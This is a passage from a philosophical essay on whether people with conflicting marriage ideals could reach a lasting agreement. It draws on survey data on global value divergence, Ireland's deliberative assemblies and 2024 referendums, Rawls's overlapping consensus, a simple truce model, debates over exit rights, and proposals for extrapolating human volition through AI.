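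Another possible explanation is self-interest, which the philosopher Nathan Cofnas thinks largely accounts for the trend. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, replies that this explanation has a gap. If Cofnas is right, people may have adopted liberal rules because they benefited from them, and they might drop the rules when the benefit ended. For the three households, that would be closer to a modus vivendi than to agreement.

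Huemer's liberalism also doesn't require a rule that permits many kinds of family. He counts only gratuitous coercion as illiberal, and a supporter of a ban on three-partner households would deny that the ban was gratuitous. The headship couple already say that husband and wife have equal worth. Everyone could become liberal in Huemer's sense and still disagree about marriage law.

The best recent evidence against convergence comes from the World Values Survey, which Akerlof and Rayo also used. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They used 40 questions about values that appeared in every wave of the survey, including whether divorce is justifiable and whether children should learn obedience. They rescaled the answers to each question to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each country. Then they calculated the standard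 deviation of those averages, which rises as the countries' average answers move further apart.

Australia and Pakistan show how the measure works. When interviewers in each country first asked whether divorce was justifiable, the average answer was 0.45 in Australia and 0.10 in Pakistan. If these were the only two countries, the standard deviation would be half the gap between them, or 0.175. In the latest surveys the averages were 0.74 and 0.15, which would raise the standard deviation to 0.295. Both countries became more accepting of divorce, but the gap grew because Australia moved further. The share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

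Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, reports that variation between countries rose by 28 per cent across all 40 questions and by 42 per cent for obedience. Jackson and Medvedev found the largest increase, 141 per cent, in views on whether homosexuality is justifiable. Divorce was also among the seven questions on which countries diverged most. Countries diverged mainly because people in rich Western countries became much more permissive while averages in Asia and Africa changed little.

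The survey has added countries over the years, and a more varied sample would produce more variation even if nobody's values changed. Jackson and Medvedev therefore looked only at countries that had taken part repeatedly, and still found divergence. Among 33 countries with data for three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but they found no clear change between the 2000s and the 2010s. These comparisons also assume that questions mean much the same thing in every country, which is hard to guarantee when they use words like "obedience".

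Other researchers have found more convergence. *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* compares 18 countries in 1995–1998 and 2010–2014, with roughly 30,000 respondents in each period. It reports a general shift towards traits typical of rich Western countries, and convergence in the qualities parents want in their children. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites an earlier analysis in which 39 of 53 countries moved towards values such as self-expression between 1960 and 2011.

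These results conflict less than they seem to. Countries can all become more liberal and still grow apart if some change faster than others. Talhelm points out that the political scientist Ronald Inglehart expected economic development to push societies in a common direction on "parallel trajectories", without producing one world culture. So Huemer could be right about the direction of change over several centuries even though Jackson and Medvedev are right that countries have grown apart over the last four decades.

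Values have also converged within regions. Akaliyski and Welzel (2020), in *Clashing Values*, found that formerly communist countries that joined the European Union moved towards Western Europe's emphasis on personal freedom between 1990 and 2014, while a new cultural divide opened elsewhere in Europe. Reflection may partly explain this shift. But those countries had also joined a richer and more powerful group whose approval they wanted, and researchers cannot separate the effect of reflection from the desire for approval using a survey.

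Talhelm suggests that modernisation sometimes gives people resources that they use to live more fully by values they already had. He offers this as a possible model, and it concerns wealth and education rather than reflection, but it fits Armstrong's worry about further extrapolation. With more time and knowledge, the headship couple and the sharing couple might each become more thoughtful supporters of the arrangement they already favour.

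Since the three households live in one country, disagreement within countries may matter more to them than differences between nations. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend within countries, as people's values grew more varied in some and less varied in others. Rigoli (2025), in *Modernization and Ideological Polarization on a Global Scale*, used 339 national surveys from the same source and found more ideological polarisation in poor countries than in rich ones. Growing richer may help people within a country to agree, but comparing rich and poor countries can't establish that.

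Men's and women's views may also diverge, which would matter if wishes about marriage cohered within each sex. Pavelea and Matysiak (2026) cite studies in which both sexes became more egalitarian about gender roles while the gap between them stayed about the same. Japan looks different on one question. According to *General perception of the diversification of child-rearing environments in Japan*, 88 per cent of respondents in 1992 agreed that married couples should have children. By 2021, only 55 per cent of men and 37 per cent of women did, a gap of 18 points.

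Almost all of these surveys measure first-order ideals. On the World Values Survey question about whether divorce is justifiable, a Catholic who thinks divorce is always wrong but would never ban it gives the same answer as one who would ban it. Countries could therefore diverge on all 40 questions while coming to agree more about what the law should allow. The surveys give no sign that this has happened, but they do not rule it out.

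### What happened in Ireland

Deliberation comes somewhat closer to extrapolation than ordinary social change does, because participants set out to learn about a question and argue it through. In April 2013 Ireland's Constitutional Convention, made up of 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, spent a weekend on same-sex marriage. Members heard speakers from both sides, talked in small groups and voted. Of those who voted, 79 per cent recommended that the constitution allow same-sex marriage. The government held a referendum on the question in May 2015, and 62 per cent of voters agreed, on a turnout of about 61 per cent.

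This was a real agreement on legal recognition, and nobody had to decide what the best marriage was before voting for it. It is less clear how much deliberation contributed. The final vote does not show how many members had changed their minds, and people who accept an invitation to spend weekends discussing the constitution may differ from those who decline. A Yes vote could also have come from someone who tolerated same-sex marriage or from someone who was delighted by it.

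Later events in Ireland were less encouraging. The Irish constitution of 1937 bases the family on marriage and refers to a woman's "duties in the home". A Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality, made up of 99 citizens and a chair, considered these passages and other matters in 2020 and 2021. It recommended protecting families not based on marriage and replacing the passage about women with a gender-neutral one obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care.

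The government held two referendums on 8 March 2024. The family amendment would have recognised families founded on marriage "or on other durable relationships", as The Conversation reports. The care amendment would have recognised the care that family members give one another, but it said only that the state would "strive" to support that care, which was weaker wording than the assembly's.

Voters rejected both amendments, although the government and most opposition parties supported them. Voice of America reports that 67.7 per cent voted No on the family amendment and 73.9 per cent on the care amendment. McMorrow (2024, *In Ireland, voters reject referendums on definition of family*) adds that the care amendment lost in all 39 constituencies, on a turnout of 44.3 per cent, and had the highest No vote of any Irish referendum.

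One explanation is that voters wanted to defend the traditional family. A commentator at EA WorldView disagreed and blamed the government for failing to connect the changes to actual policies. Verfassungsblog's *Rejecting Lip Service or Validating 1930s Family Values?* (2024) makes a similar point by comparing the vote with the referendums of 2015 and 2018. In those years the constitution was an obstacle to legalising same-sex marriage and abortion, so a Yes vote led directly to legal reform. In 2024 voters had to judge more abstract statements about families and care.

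The campaign may have mattered as well. Gallagher (2024), in *Post referendum reflections*, writes that many supporters of the amendments "virtually held their noses" and praised them as better than nothing, while all the conviction was on the other side. The Yes votes on the two questions had a correlation of 0.96, so places with more support for one almost always had more support for the other. This could reflect a general judgement on the government or the campaign, or a general attachment to traditional families.

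Ireland's electoral commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, surveyed 3,557 people leaving 185 polling stations for its *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024). The main reasons people gave for voting No in the family referendum were the vague wording, a lack of information, and seeing no need for the change or not agreeing with it, each given by between 16 and 27 per cent of No voters. Only 4 per cent said they wanted to protect the concept of the family, 6 per cent mentioned the role of mothers or women, and 7 per cent cited distrust of the government or a protest against it.

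About half the sample also answered questions about social attitudes. Among No voters on the family amendment, 93 per cent thought men should take as much responsibility as women for home and children, as did 96 per cent of Yes voters. The groups differed more on whether family life suffers when a woman has a full-time job, which 36 per cent of No voters and 24 per cent of Yes voters believed. Traditional views therefore probably explain part of the vote, but most No voters did not want to return to the family roles of 1937.

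The survey may understate traditional views. Only 57 per cent of its respondents said they had voted No on the family amendment, compared with 68 per cent of actual voters, and the commission thinks this is probably because No voters more often refused an interview. Those who refused could have been more traditional than those who took part. "Not agreeing with the change" might also cover moral objections to unmarried families. Misunderstanding explains only part of the result, because 59 per cent of No voters knew that the amendment would give different types of families the same constitutional rights.

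The amendment did not define "durable relationship", so the three partners could have hoped that it covered them, and the headship couple could have voted No for fear that it did. Such a couple might willingly leave the three alone and still refuse to agree to a principle whose limits were unclear. The vote denied unmarried families constitutional recognition but left them as free to live together as before.

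The assembly's deliberation had little effect on people who had not taken part. Only 47 per cent of the voters in the commission's survey knew about the citizens' assembly on gender equality. The members had months to hear evidence and one another's reasons, while many voters had a leaflet and a rather half-hearted campaign. The government had also changed the assembly's text, so nobody can say how the public would have voted on the original proposal.

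Even the members' values were far from extrapolated. A weekend of talks in 2013 could correct some factual mistakes about same-sex couples, but it could do little else that Yudkowsky's procedure requires. The members also knew they were advising on a law for the country they already lived in, which may have made agreement easier than it would be after extrapolation.

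## Whether the agreement would last

The members of Ireland's assemblies only had to vote, but the three households would have to keep their agreement for generations, while their numbers changed and their children formed their own beliefs. How long the agreement lasted would depend partly on why they had made it.

### Catholics, Protestants and a change of power

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) compares a modus vivendi to a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Sensible negotiators look for terms that neither state would gain by breaking, and make sure both sides know this. Each state then keeps the treaty out of self-interest, which includes its interest in a reputation for keeping treaties. But each would pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions changed.

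His historical example is religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They could accept toleration while neither side was able to win, but whichever side became dominant would have abandoned it.

To illustrate an overlapping consensus, Rawls imagines three groups of citizens. The first holds a religious doctrine of free faith that leads to toleration, much like Locke's. The second holds a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's. The third has no complete philosophy, but thinks that fair terms of cooperation normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. The headship couple, the sharing couple and the grandmother could belong to these groups, in that order.

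His test is whether each group would still support the agreement if that group became dominant. The headship couple pass if they would still leave the three partners alone once most voters shared the couple's view of marriage.

The Southern Baptist delegates of 2025 fail this test on legal recognition, because their view of the law's purpose is close to the one both churches held in the sixteenth century. They might pass the test on "no punishment", though nobody knows whether they would seek criminal penalties if they had the votes.

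Not everyone has to pass the test. Rawls thinks that views like those of the sixteenth century do little harm as long as few people hold them and most citizens expect this to continue. But 40 per cent of people favour headship in the earlier invented figures, so their reasons for keeping the agreement matter a great deal. Utilitarians might fail the test too. Their theory could not guarantee a small group's freedom if suppressing the group sometimes produced more total satisfaction, as it did with the 200 neighbours.

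### How a truce could turn into a consensus

Toleration began after the Reformation as a truce, which people accepted reluctantly because the alternative was endless civil war. Rawls describes how later generations might come to believe in toleration.

The process depends on most people's beliefs being fairly loose. Most people have not worked out whether their religion requires, allows or forbids toleration, so they can grow up under a tolerant constitution, see that it works and become attached to it without settling the question. If they later notice a conflict, they may adjust their religious beliefs rather than give up the constitution.

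Rawls gives three reasons why this attachment would grow, though he calls the whole account a conjecture. Settling basic rights once and for all takes them off the political agenda, so nobody has to win the next election to keep them. Citizens can check arguments about the rules using common sense and uncontroversial science. Living under such rules also teaches people to compromise. He compares these habits to capital, which builds up slowly and loses value unless people renew it.

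Religions sometimes revise their teaching on the family under political pressure. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the example of Mormon polygamy. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a defining practice until the federal government put the church under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

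So the Mormons came to believe sincerely in a concession they had first made unwillingly, much as Rawls expects. But the government had coerced them into it, and they ended up with a narrower view of which families to permit, so the same process could also make people believe in a ban.

American opinion on same-sex marriage has not fit Rawls's conjecture very well so far. The Supreme Court tried to settle the question in 2015, but Republicans' support has fallen sharply since 2022. Rawls was writing about change over generations, so eleven years is a short test. The court also decided the matter for many people who had never agreed to a truce, and the Southern Baptists are still trying to reopen it.

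### A model of the truce

A small invented model shows how much a group's reasons matter. As before, o is the weight the group gives to living its own way and m is the weight it gives to making others conform. If it breaks the truce, it wins with probability p and gets o + m. If it loses, it gets nothing. Fighting costs c either way. The truce gives it o, so it keeps the truce when o is at least p(o + m) − c. Rearranged, this says:

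c ≥ pm − (1 − p)o

The group therefore weighs what it expects to gain from making others conform against the burden of fighting and the risk of losing some of its own way of life.

Suppose o is 10, m is 4 and c is 1. The truce is worth 10 and fighting is worth 14p − 1, so the truce breaks once p exceeds 11/14, or about 0.79. If the other side has the same numbers, the truce holds only while each side's chance of winning is between about 0.21 and 0.79. The truce could also break because the sides misjudge their chances. If each believed its chance of winning was 0.8, both would fight, although at least one of them would be wrong.

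More meddlesome groups break a truce more readily. When m is 15, a group fights if its chance of winning exceeds 44 per cent, so even two evenly matched groups would break the truce.

Now suppose the group also values the permissive rule itself, with a weight of r. Keeping the truce is then worth 10 + r. With o, m and c back at 10, 4 and 1, the group behaves like this:

| Chance of winning | Value of fighting | r = 0 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
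|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | Keeps the truce | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 80% | 10.2 | Breaks it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 95% | 12.3 | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| 100% | 13 | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it |

A group that is certain to win keeps the rule only if r + c is at least m. If it also controls the police and the courts, it may lose almost nothing by suppressing other households. In that case c is close to zero and r alone must be at least m, which is roughly Rawls's test in numbers.

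A weight poorly represents some people's support for the rule. A headship couple who follow Locke, for example, think they have no authority to coerce their neighbours, however much they would like the result, so they would keep the rule at any value of m.

### Doubts about whether the others will comply

People who sincerely value the rule may still break it if they expect others to. Philosophers call this the assurance problem.

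Suppose the sharing camp and the headship camp both value the rule at 4. If everyone keeps it, each camp gets 14, which is better than the 13 it would get from a certain victory. But suppose a camp that keeps the rule while the other breaks it gets nothing. If a camp had even odds of winning, it could expect to get 6 by striking first. It would therefore keep the rule only if it thought there was at least a 43 per cent chance (6/14) that the other camp would too. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would need to be at least 73 per cent sure. Two camps that both prefer the rule to victory could still fight because they didn't trust each other.

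In *The Fragility of Consensus* (2015), John Thrasher and Kevin Vallier argue that Rawls does not solve this problem. In Rawls's later work, citizens reassure one another by debating basic political questions in terms that everyone can share. But someone who plans to break the agreement can use the same terms, so using them is weak evidence of sincerity. Once a few people seem insincere, doubt can spread. Thrasher and Vallier prefer an arrangement that does not require citizens to reason in the same public terms.

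Brian Kogelmann and Stephen Stich (2016), in *When Public Reason Fails Us*, share the worry but think it can help for people to explain how their own religion or philosophy supports the shared rules. People reveal more when they do this, because they can lose something by saying so. A Southern Baptist pastor who tells his congregation that scripture forbids them to coerce the three partners may lose members, so the partners learn more from that sermon than from hearing him praise equality on television.

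A defender of Rawls could reply that people also learn from experience. If headship supporters win several elections and leave the three partners alone each time, the partners have better evidence than any speech could provide. But this kind of trust takes a long time to build, and one broken promise could destroy it.

The assurance problem also applies to agreements about building an AI, because a builder who had supported a plan to extrapolate everyone's volition could drop it after gaining power. Arbital suggests that people could agree on the plan in advance and set up checks and commitments so that those who later built the AI would still follow it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent AI might make contracts iron-clad. The three households would then not need to trust one another's intentions, but they would also have fewer chances to learn whether those intentions had changed.

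### Birth rates and the children who stay

A group can also become dominant without persuading anybody. In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann argues that strict religious groups are growing because they have many more children than their neighbours and most of those children stay in the group. Over several generations this could reverse the trend towards secular and liberal values.

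Some of the groups he discusses have kept growing. The Israel Democracy Institute put ultra-Orthodox Jews at about 14 per cent of Israel's population in 2024, and ultra-Orthodox women have more than six children on average. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College counted about 400,000 Amish in North America that year, and their numbers have been doubling roughly every 20 years. But conservative religious groups do not always grow. By its own count, the Southern Baptist Convention fell from about 16.3 million members in 2006 to 12.7 million in 2024.

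Whether children keep their parents' ideal can matter as much as how many children are born. Suppose again that 40 per cent of people favour headship. Headship couples have three children each, other couples have 1.6, and no children from other homes adopt headship. If 80 per cent of children from headship families keep their parents' ideal, the headship share rises to 44 per cent after one generation, 48 after two and 51 after three. If only 60 per cent keep it, the share falls to 33, then 29, then 26 per cent, even though headship couples still have almost twice as many children as other couples.

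A growing group threatens the agreement only if it wants others to conform. The Amish mostly stay out of politics and show little interest in making other Americans live as they do, so their m in the model is small. A growing group that thought the law should uphold its view of marriage could threaten the agreement.

The shrinking side might also break the truce first. Suppose it has even odds of winning a fight now, but expects the truce to last only half the period it cares about and expects to lose everything after that. The truce is then worth 5 to it instead of 10, and fighting now is worth 6. So it has a reason to write its own ideal into the constitution while it still can, even if the growing side has no plans to attack. A forecast like Kaufmann's could make an agreement less stable even if the forecast was wrong.

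Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a more hopeful kind of selection. People who care about the distant future may save more and perhaps have more children, so their values could spread without coercion. But they point out that patient people can be selfish or committed to a mistaken ideology. Also, if an AI settled the main questions soon, such slow growth would have little time to affect the answer.

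### When people go on reflecting

Rawls says support will survive a change of power as long as people's views are "affirmed and not revised". His test therefore does not cover changes in the views themselves, which extrapolation is likely to cause.

Extrapolation may also weaken the process that turns a truce into a consensus. Rawls relies on people not having worked out how their political principles fit with their religion, and extrapolated people would have worked it out. Some headship couples would discover that their faith supports toleration, as Locke thought. Others might conclude that they had tolerated the three partners only out of habit and that their faith requires a ban. If they had lived under the permissive rule for a long time, they might revise their faith instead. Yudkowsky's procedure might supply some of this experience, because it extrapolates people who have grown up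 together.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that present agreement is good evidence about where reflection would lead. People have done little moral reflection so far, so they may have had no chance to diverge. Two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but very far apart after 100 miles. People also have practical reasons to conform, because those with unusual moral views can lose friends and trading partners.

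Much of today's agreement concerns things that are useful for many purposes, such as health, wealth and autonomy. The headship couple and the sharing couple both want healthy children and enough money. A rich society could give both couples all they need of these things and leave them to disagree about everything else.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that as people get richer, they satisfy their ordinary self-interested wants and spend more on wants that are harder to satisfy, which need not be generous. In the model, o might be easy to satisfy, since a couple can live by headship in only one home. But m might keep growing, because there would always be more households to correct. Abundance could then make the couple less willing to keep the truce. It could equally make them less anxious about their own way of life and so less inclined to interfere. The model does not determine which is more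 likely.

### Gray's case for a truce

The British philosopher John Gray thinks a truce is enough. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he distinguishes the liberal project of finding the best way of life, on which rational people would eventually agree, from that of finding terms on which people with different ways of life can live in peace. He defends the second and wants to give up the first.

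Gray argues that there are many genuine human goods, that they conflict, and that no single ranking of them is right for everyone. Obedience and independence might both be goods, for example, but no family could maximise both. Gray thinks the same conflicts affect ideas of justice, so he does not expect people to agree on Rawls's political principles either. He thinks people can live together without shared values if they have common institutions in which to negotiate. But even for the sake of peace, he would not accept a regime that practised slavery or torture.

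The three households might find this a relief, because they would not need a principle that everyone could affirm after endless reflection. They could agree on inheritance this year and school lessons next year, and revise the terms as circumstances changed. A headship couple who could never honestly endorse a right to live in a household of three might still sign a practical settlement.

But a truce protects the strong better than the weak. If the three partners and their allies had only a 5 per cent chance of winning a conflict, their opponents would have a 95 per cent chance and, with the earlier numbers, would break the truce. The partners would need some other protection, such as a constitution that was hard to change, or a larger group that needed their votes.

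Rawls also thinks that keeping basic rights open to negotiation raises the stakes of politics and makes public life more hostile. Insecure rights would affect the partners' ordinary decisions too. One of them might hesitate to give up a job for childcare if the next election could end her legal claim to the children.

Gray's view is more convincing for groups of similar strength and for questions that people can safely reopen. Schools can change their lessons every few years, for example, but changing a child's legal parents that often would cause harm.

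### Enforcing a rule that people no longer support

A powerful AI could make a permissive rule last without anyone's support. If it stopped every attempt to break the rule, each group's chance of winning would be zero, so even a very meddlesome group would keep the peace. If after 300 years everybody had come to want a ban on the three partners' kind of household, and the AI still prevented one, the rule would remain in force even though the agreement had ended.

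An AI that carried out people's wishes could have the opposite effect, because it would give a majority no strategic reason to hold back. A majority whose wishes cohered would be certain to get its way and would lose almost nothing in doing so. In the model, p would be 1 and c would be 0, so the majority would leave the others alone only if it valued the permissive rule at least as much as making them conform.

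Yudkowsky sees this danger. He admitted that a majority might disenfranchise a minority, imagining 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity forming one coherent group and 20 per cent another. Instead of disenfranchising the smaller group, the larger one might make sure that the smaller group's members grew up to be as selfish as the rest. He calls this "a real possibility" but does not rule it out in the starting design, for much the same reasons that he leaves out a list of rights.

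The bill of rights that he expects humanity to choose would be part of the process that replaces the first one. People might even impose it on every later system, "even if we change our minds later". Such a clause would protect the three partners very well if it covered them. But it would last through enforcement rather than continued support, because its purpose would be to hold after people stopped agreeing with it. A bill of rights that defined marriage as joining one man and one woman would bind later generations just as firmly.

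Elsewhere in the essay he ties the rules more closely to what people want. He says a rule should change now if people would predictably be horrified by it later. As people became wiser, their direct votes would gradually replace the AI's guesses about their wishes. He also describes the AI as a breathing space for humanity to grow up, and doesn't expect people to use it forever. Under this version, a permissive rule would last only as long as people wanted it.

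Arbital describes a further safeguard in case most people turn out to be selfish. The AI would first extrapolate everyone, then extrapolate the people who had contributed to the project and let them approve or reject the result, but not edit it. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would act without any concern for others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors rejected this result too, the AI would shut down.

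The filter in the middle is a little like Rawls's test, since it depends on what people would do if they became dominant. But it would not exclude a headship supporter who wanted to ban the three partners' household out of concern for their souls. It also gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has. If most of them were individualists like Yudkowsky, the headship couple might not regard the surviving rule as one they had agreed to.

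A commenter on the article argues that the obvious way to avoid conflict is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal weight, by contrast, would take influence away from many powerful people, including researchers, investors and regulators. The commenter's approach is sensible for a truce, but the three partners have little power to begin with, so it would give them little influence over the marriage laws.

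### What happens if the households fail to agree

The terms of any bargain depend on what each side can expect without a deal. Thomas Cederborg's objection to bargaining from a dictator lottery shows how bad those terms can be. The scheme he criticised builds on a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which delegates for different views bargain in a kind of parliament and can use more of their influence on the decisions they care about most. The lottery is held only if they fail to agree.

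Suppose that 1 per cent of people would create hell for everyone else if they won. For the other 99 per cent, heaven is worth 1, nothing is worth 0 and hell is worth −100. The lottery is then worth:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This lottery is worth slightly less than nothing, so the 99 per cent would accept a deal that gave them nothing, as long as the 1 per cent promised not to create hell. If the harm were only 10 times as large as the good, the lottery would be worth 0.89 and the 99 per cent could insist on almost everything they wanted. Family law may have a similar imbalance between harm and good. A law that left the three partners alone might improve their lives modestly, while one that took away their children could ruin their lives.

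Cederborg writes on his Effective Altruism Forum profile that the likely outcome is "massively worse than extinction" and that nobody noticed the flaw for over a decade. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he proposes to give each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. The three partners would then have a say in whether their neighbours' wishes about them counted. His proposal resembles Sen's protected sphere but does not depend on the neighbours choosing to hold back. Unlike Dworkin's rule, it does not exclude every preference about other people, so a grandmother's wish to help her grandchildren could still count if they welcomed it.

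The truce model also changes if losing means persecution, so that the loser gets, say, −10 instead of nothing. With o, m and c at 10, 4 and 1, a group then keeps the truce until its chance of winning exceeds 87.5 per cent, up from 79 per cent. Fear of persecution makes groups more careful, but it also lets a group that would treat losers cruelly demand better terms than a gentler group could.

Moorhouse and MacAskill see both promise and danger in this kind of bargaining. People with different values can often make deals that give each side most of what it wants. If one group mainly wanted a traditional society in our galaxy and another had plans for all the other galaxies, each could get almost everything it wanted. On a smaller scale, headship families might accept having their own towns, with their own customs, and leave everyone else alone.

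Such deals work best when people want different things. Two groups that both care about worship but serve different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist. The Southern Baptists and CBE International are in a similar position, because both care about Christian marriage and each thinks the other teaches it wrongly. A town of their own will not satisfy headship supporters if they want every marriage to follow their ideal.

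People can also bargain with threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Alice threatening to mistreat animals because Bob cares about them and she does not. A political faction could likewise threaten to have officials remove the three partners' children unless the partners supported its tax plan. Whether or not they gave in, the partners would be worse off than if the faction had never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented such threats, or that it would be stable. They say they have not studied the problem closely.

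Majority rule would not solve the problem, because a majority may ban something that most of its members care little about but that matters a great deal to a minority. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the result of bargaining can depend on its timing. People who still need ordinary goods may settle for those, but once they are rich they may hold out for things that are much harder to provide. The three partners might therefore get better terms from the headship couple now than after a century of abundance, if they could make the couple's descendants keep the deal.

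## People who cannot easily leave, and children

The bargains described so far treat each household as one party. But a headship household contains a wife and children as well as a husband, and three partners may not be equally content with their arrangement. A natural rule, to permit every family that its members accept, is hard to apply to a wife who accepts her marriage because she has nowhere else to live, and harder to apply to her daughters, who did not choose the family.

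### Kukathas on the freedom to leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks freedom to leave deals with most of the difficulty. He pictures a free society as an archipelago of communities in a sea of mutual toleration. Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that each association sets its own rules and may enforce them on its members, while anyone unwilling to comply can leave or face exclusion.

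Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, quotes Kukathas's claim that the right to leave is a person's "only fundamental right". Kukathas thinks people have this right even if their community denies it, and that every other right either follows from it or depends on the community. He does not base it on personal autonomy, because many communities do not value autonomy, and because he thinks that even people who do value it owe much of what they cherish to whim and accident. So, for Kukathas, the wife in the headship marriage need not have examined her life before accepting it, as long as nobody may stop her from leaving.

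The three households could agree to this fairly easily, because the sharing couple would not have to approve of headship and the headship couple would not have to change how they live.

An obvious objection is that a girl can grow up never wanting to leave. Kukathas answers that people are free if they may act on their preferences, whatever those preferences are. He has a point, because a state that looked into the origins of people's wishes could find a reason to overrule almost anyone, including the sharing wife, who also learned her ideals from somebody. But the legal philosopher Leslie Green warned that a society risks becoming "a mosaic of tyrannies" if it neglects the minorities within its minorities.

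### Okin's reply

In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied to defenders of exit that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. *Religious freedom vs. sex equality* (Song, 2006) sets out Okin's reasons. Girls are more likely than their brothers to get a poor education and to be raised in ways that damage their self-esteem and teach them to defer to those above them. Their families may also push them into early or arranged marriages that they have no power to end. At 20, a woman in such a community may have two children and no wages, which makes it harder for her to leave than for a brother with a trade.

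Okin also thought that many of these women did not want to leave. They wanted fair treatment in a community they loved, and a right of exit only lets them choose one or the other.

Fagan gives an example from Sawitri Saharso's research on married Hindustani women in the Netherlands, some of whom had abusive husbands. Dutch law let them divorce like anyone else. But many had learned that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally and that a woman gains her standing through marriage. Their religion forbade divorce and remarriage, and parents who took a daughter back would share her disgrace.

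These women faced more than a prohibition or a threat of banishment. Fagan adds a third kind of constraint, which applies when leaving would make a person lose her sense of who she is. He accepts that many people leave their communities and build good lives elsewhere, but he objects that theorists assume everyone has a similar ability to do so.

In reply to Okin, Kukathas (2001), in *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?*, agrees that feminism and multiculturalism conflict but gives priority to multiculturalism. Phillips (2007), in *Multiculturalism without Culture*, also responds to Okin. She accepts much of Okin's case but criticises her for taking examples from sometimes sensational newspaper reports and for suggesting that some women might be better off if their culture became extinct.

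*Gender, Choice and Partiality* (2006) defends Rawls against Okin with the example of Fatima, who grows up in an orthodox religion and marries a man she expects to obey. Her upbringing clearly influenced her, but Rawls assumes that nearly all adults can form and revise their own idea of a good life. Denying that Fatima can do this would class her with people whom the state may bar from making contracts.

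### How much staying proves

Fatima may be capable of choosing and still have only bad options. Suppose a wife values her marriage at v and life outside it at u, but would lose k in money, friends and time with her children by leaving. She stays as long as v is at least u − k.

If she would lose nothing by leaving, her staying shows that she likes the marriage at least as much as the alternative. But if the alternative is worth 10 to her (u = 10) and she would lose 8 by leaving (k = 8), she would stay in a marriage worth only 2. A neighbour who sees only that she stays cannot tell whether the marriage is worth 2 or 12 to her.

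She may also be wrong about u. If she has heard since childhood that women outside the community live in misery, she may estimate it at 3. She would then stay in a marriage worth nothing to her even if leaving meant losing only 3.

Extrapolation would correct her estimate of u, much as it corrects Fred's guess about the boxes. It would not reduce k, which depends on things like who owns the house and who gets the children. It might not change v either, because she might still regard being an obedient wife as the centre of who she is.

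### Making it easier to leave

The obvious remedy is to make leaving easier, but each way of doing this also changes the household that the others had agreed to tolerate.

| What leaving may need | What it gives the headship wife | How it changes the household |
|---|---|---|
| Information | She knows her legal rights and how other people live | The husband can no longer shelter the family from outside influences |
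| Schooling | She could earn a living | The family must prepare daughters for jobs it hopes they will never take |
| Property | She owns a share of what the couple build up | The husband's last word on money carries less weight |
| Divorce and custody | She can end the marriage without his consent and still see her children | A lifelong vow becomes, in law, a promise that either can withdraw |
| Somewhere to go | A refuge and some income support her at first | She always has an alternative to obedience |

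Providing information can involve compulsion. Phillips describes how Britain and the Netherlands began requiring immigrants to take language and citizenship courses or tests. Supporters said compulsory classes would free older women from seclusion at home and dependence on male relatives. This is a serious argument, because a woman who cannot read a lease or talk to the police will struggle to leave. But Phillips also noticed people with no record of supporting women's rights using such claims to justify their dislike of minorities. A family that hears such people demand that it take classes may reasonably see this as an attack.

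The disagreement over schooling goes deeper. Song reports that the political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev asks for a minimal education, awareness of an adequate range of options, and freedom from coercion to stay, all of which a headship family could provide. Okin wanted all teaching, including religious teaching, to be non-sexist, and children to learn thoroughly about other beliefs. With Rob Reich she added that families and schools should themselves be egalitarian, because parents and teachers teach by example. A headship family cannot meet that last condition without giving up headship.

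Property rules can threaten a community as well as a marriage. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, observes that common ownership of land can trap people by leaving them nothing to sell. The Hutterites, for example, are a Christian group who hold their goods in common. Two members expelled from a Canadian colony sued for a share of its assets, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them. A ruling in their favor would have made leaving much easier, but it might also have forced colonies to sell land whenever enough people left, making communal life harder for those who stayed.

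Some people want marriage to be hard to leave. *The Price of Exit* (2022) points out that shared property, barriers to divorce and shared custody reflect both a couple's commitment and the vulnerability that comes from depending on each other. A wife who gives up her job to raise children takes less risk if her husband cannot leave easily. Since 1997 Louisiana has let couples choose a "covenant marriage", which is harder to dissolve than an ordinary one. If the law made every marriage as easy to leave as a flat-share, it would take away something the headship couple, and many others, marry for.

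The law can partly avoid this by reducing the cost of leaving more for the dependent spouse than for the other. If a husband must share his savings and pay maintenance, his dependent wife can afford to leave, while he still has a strong reason to stay.

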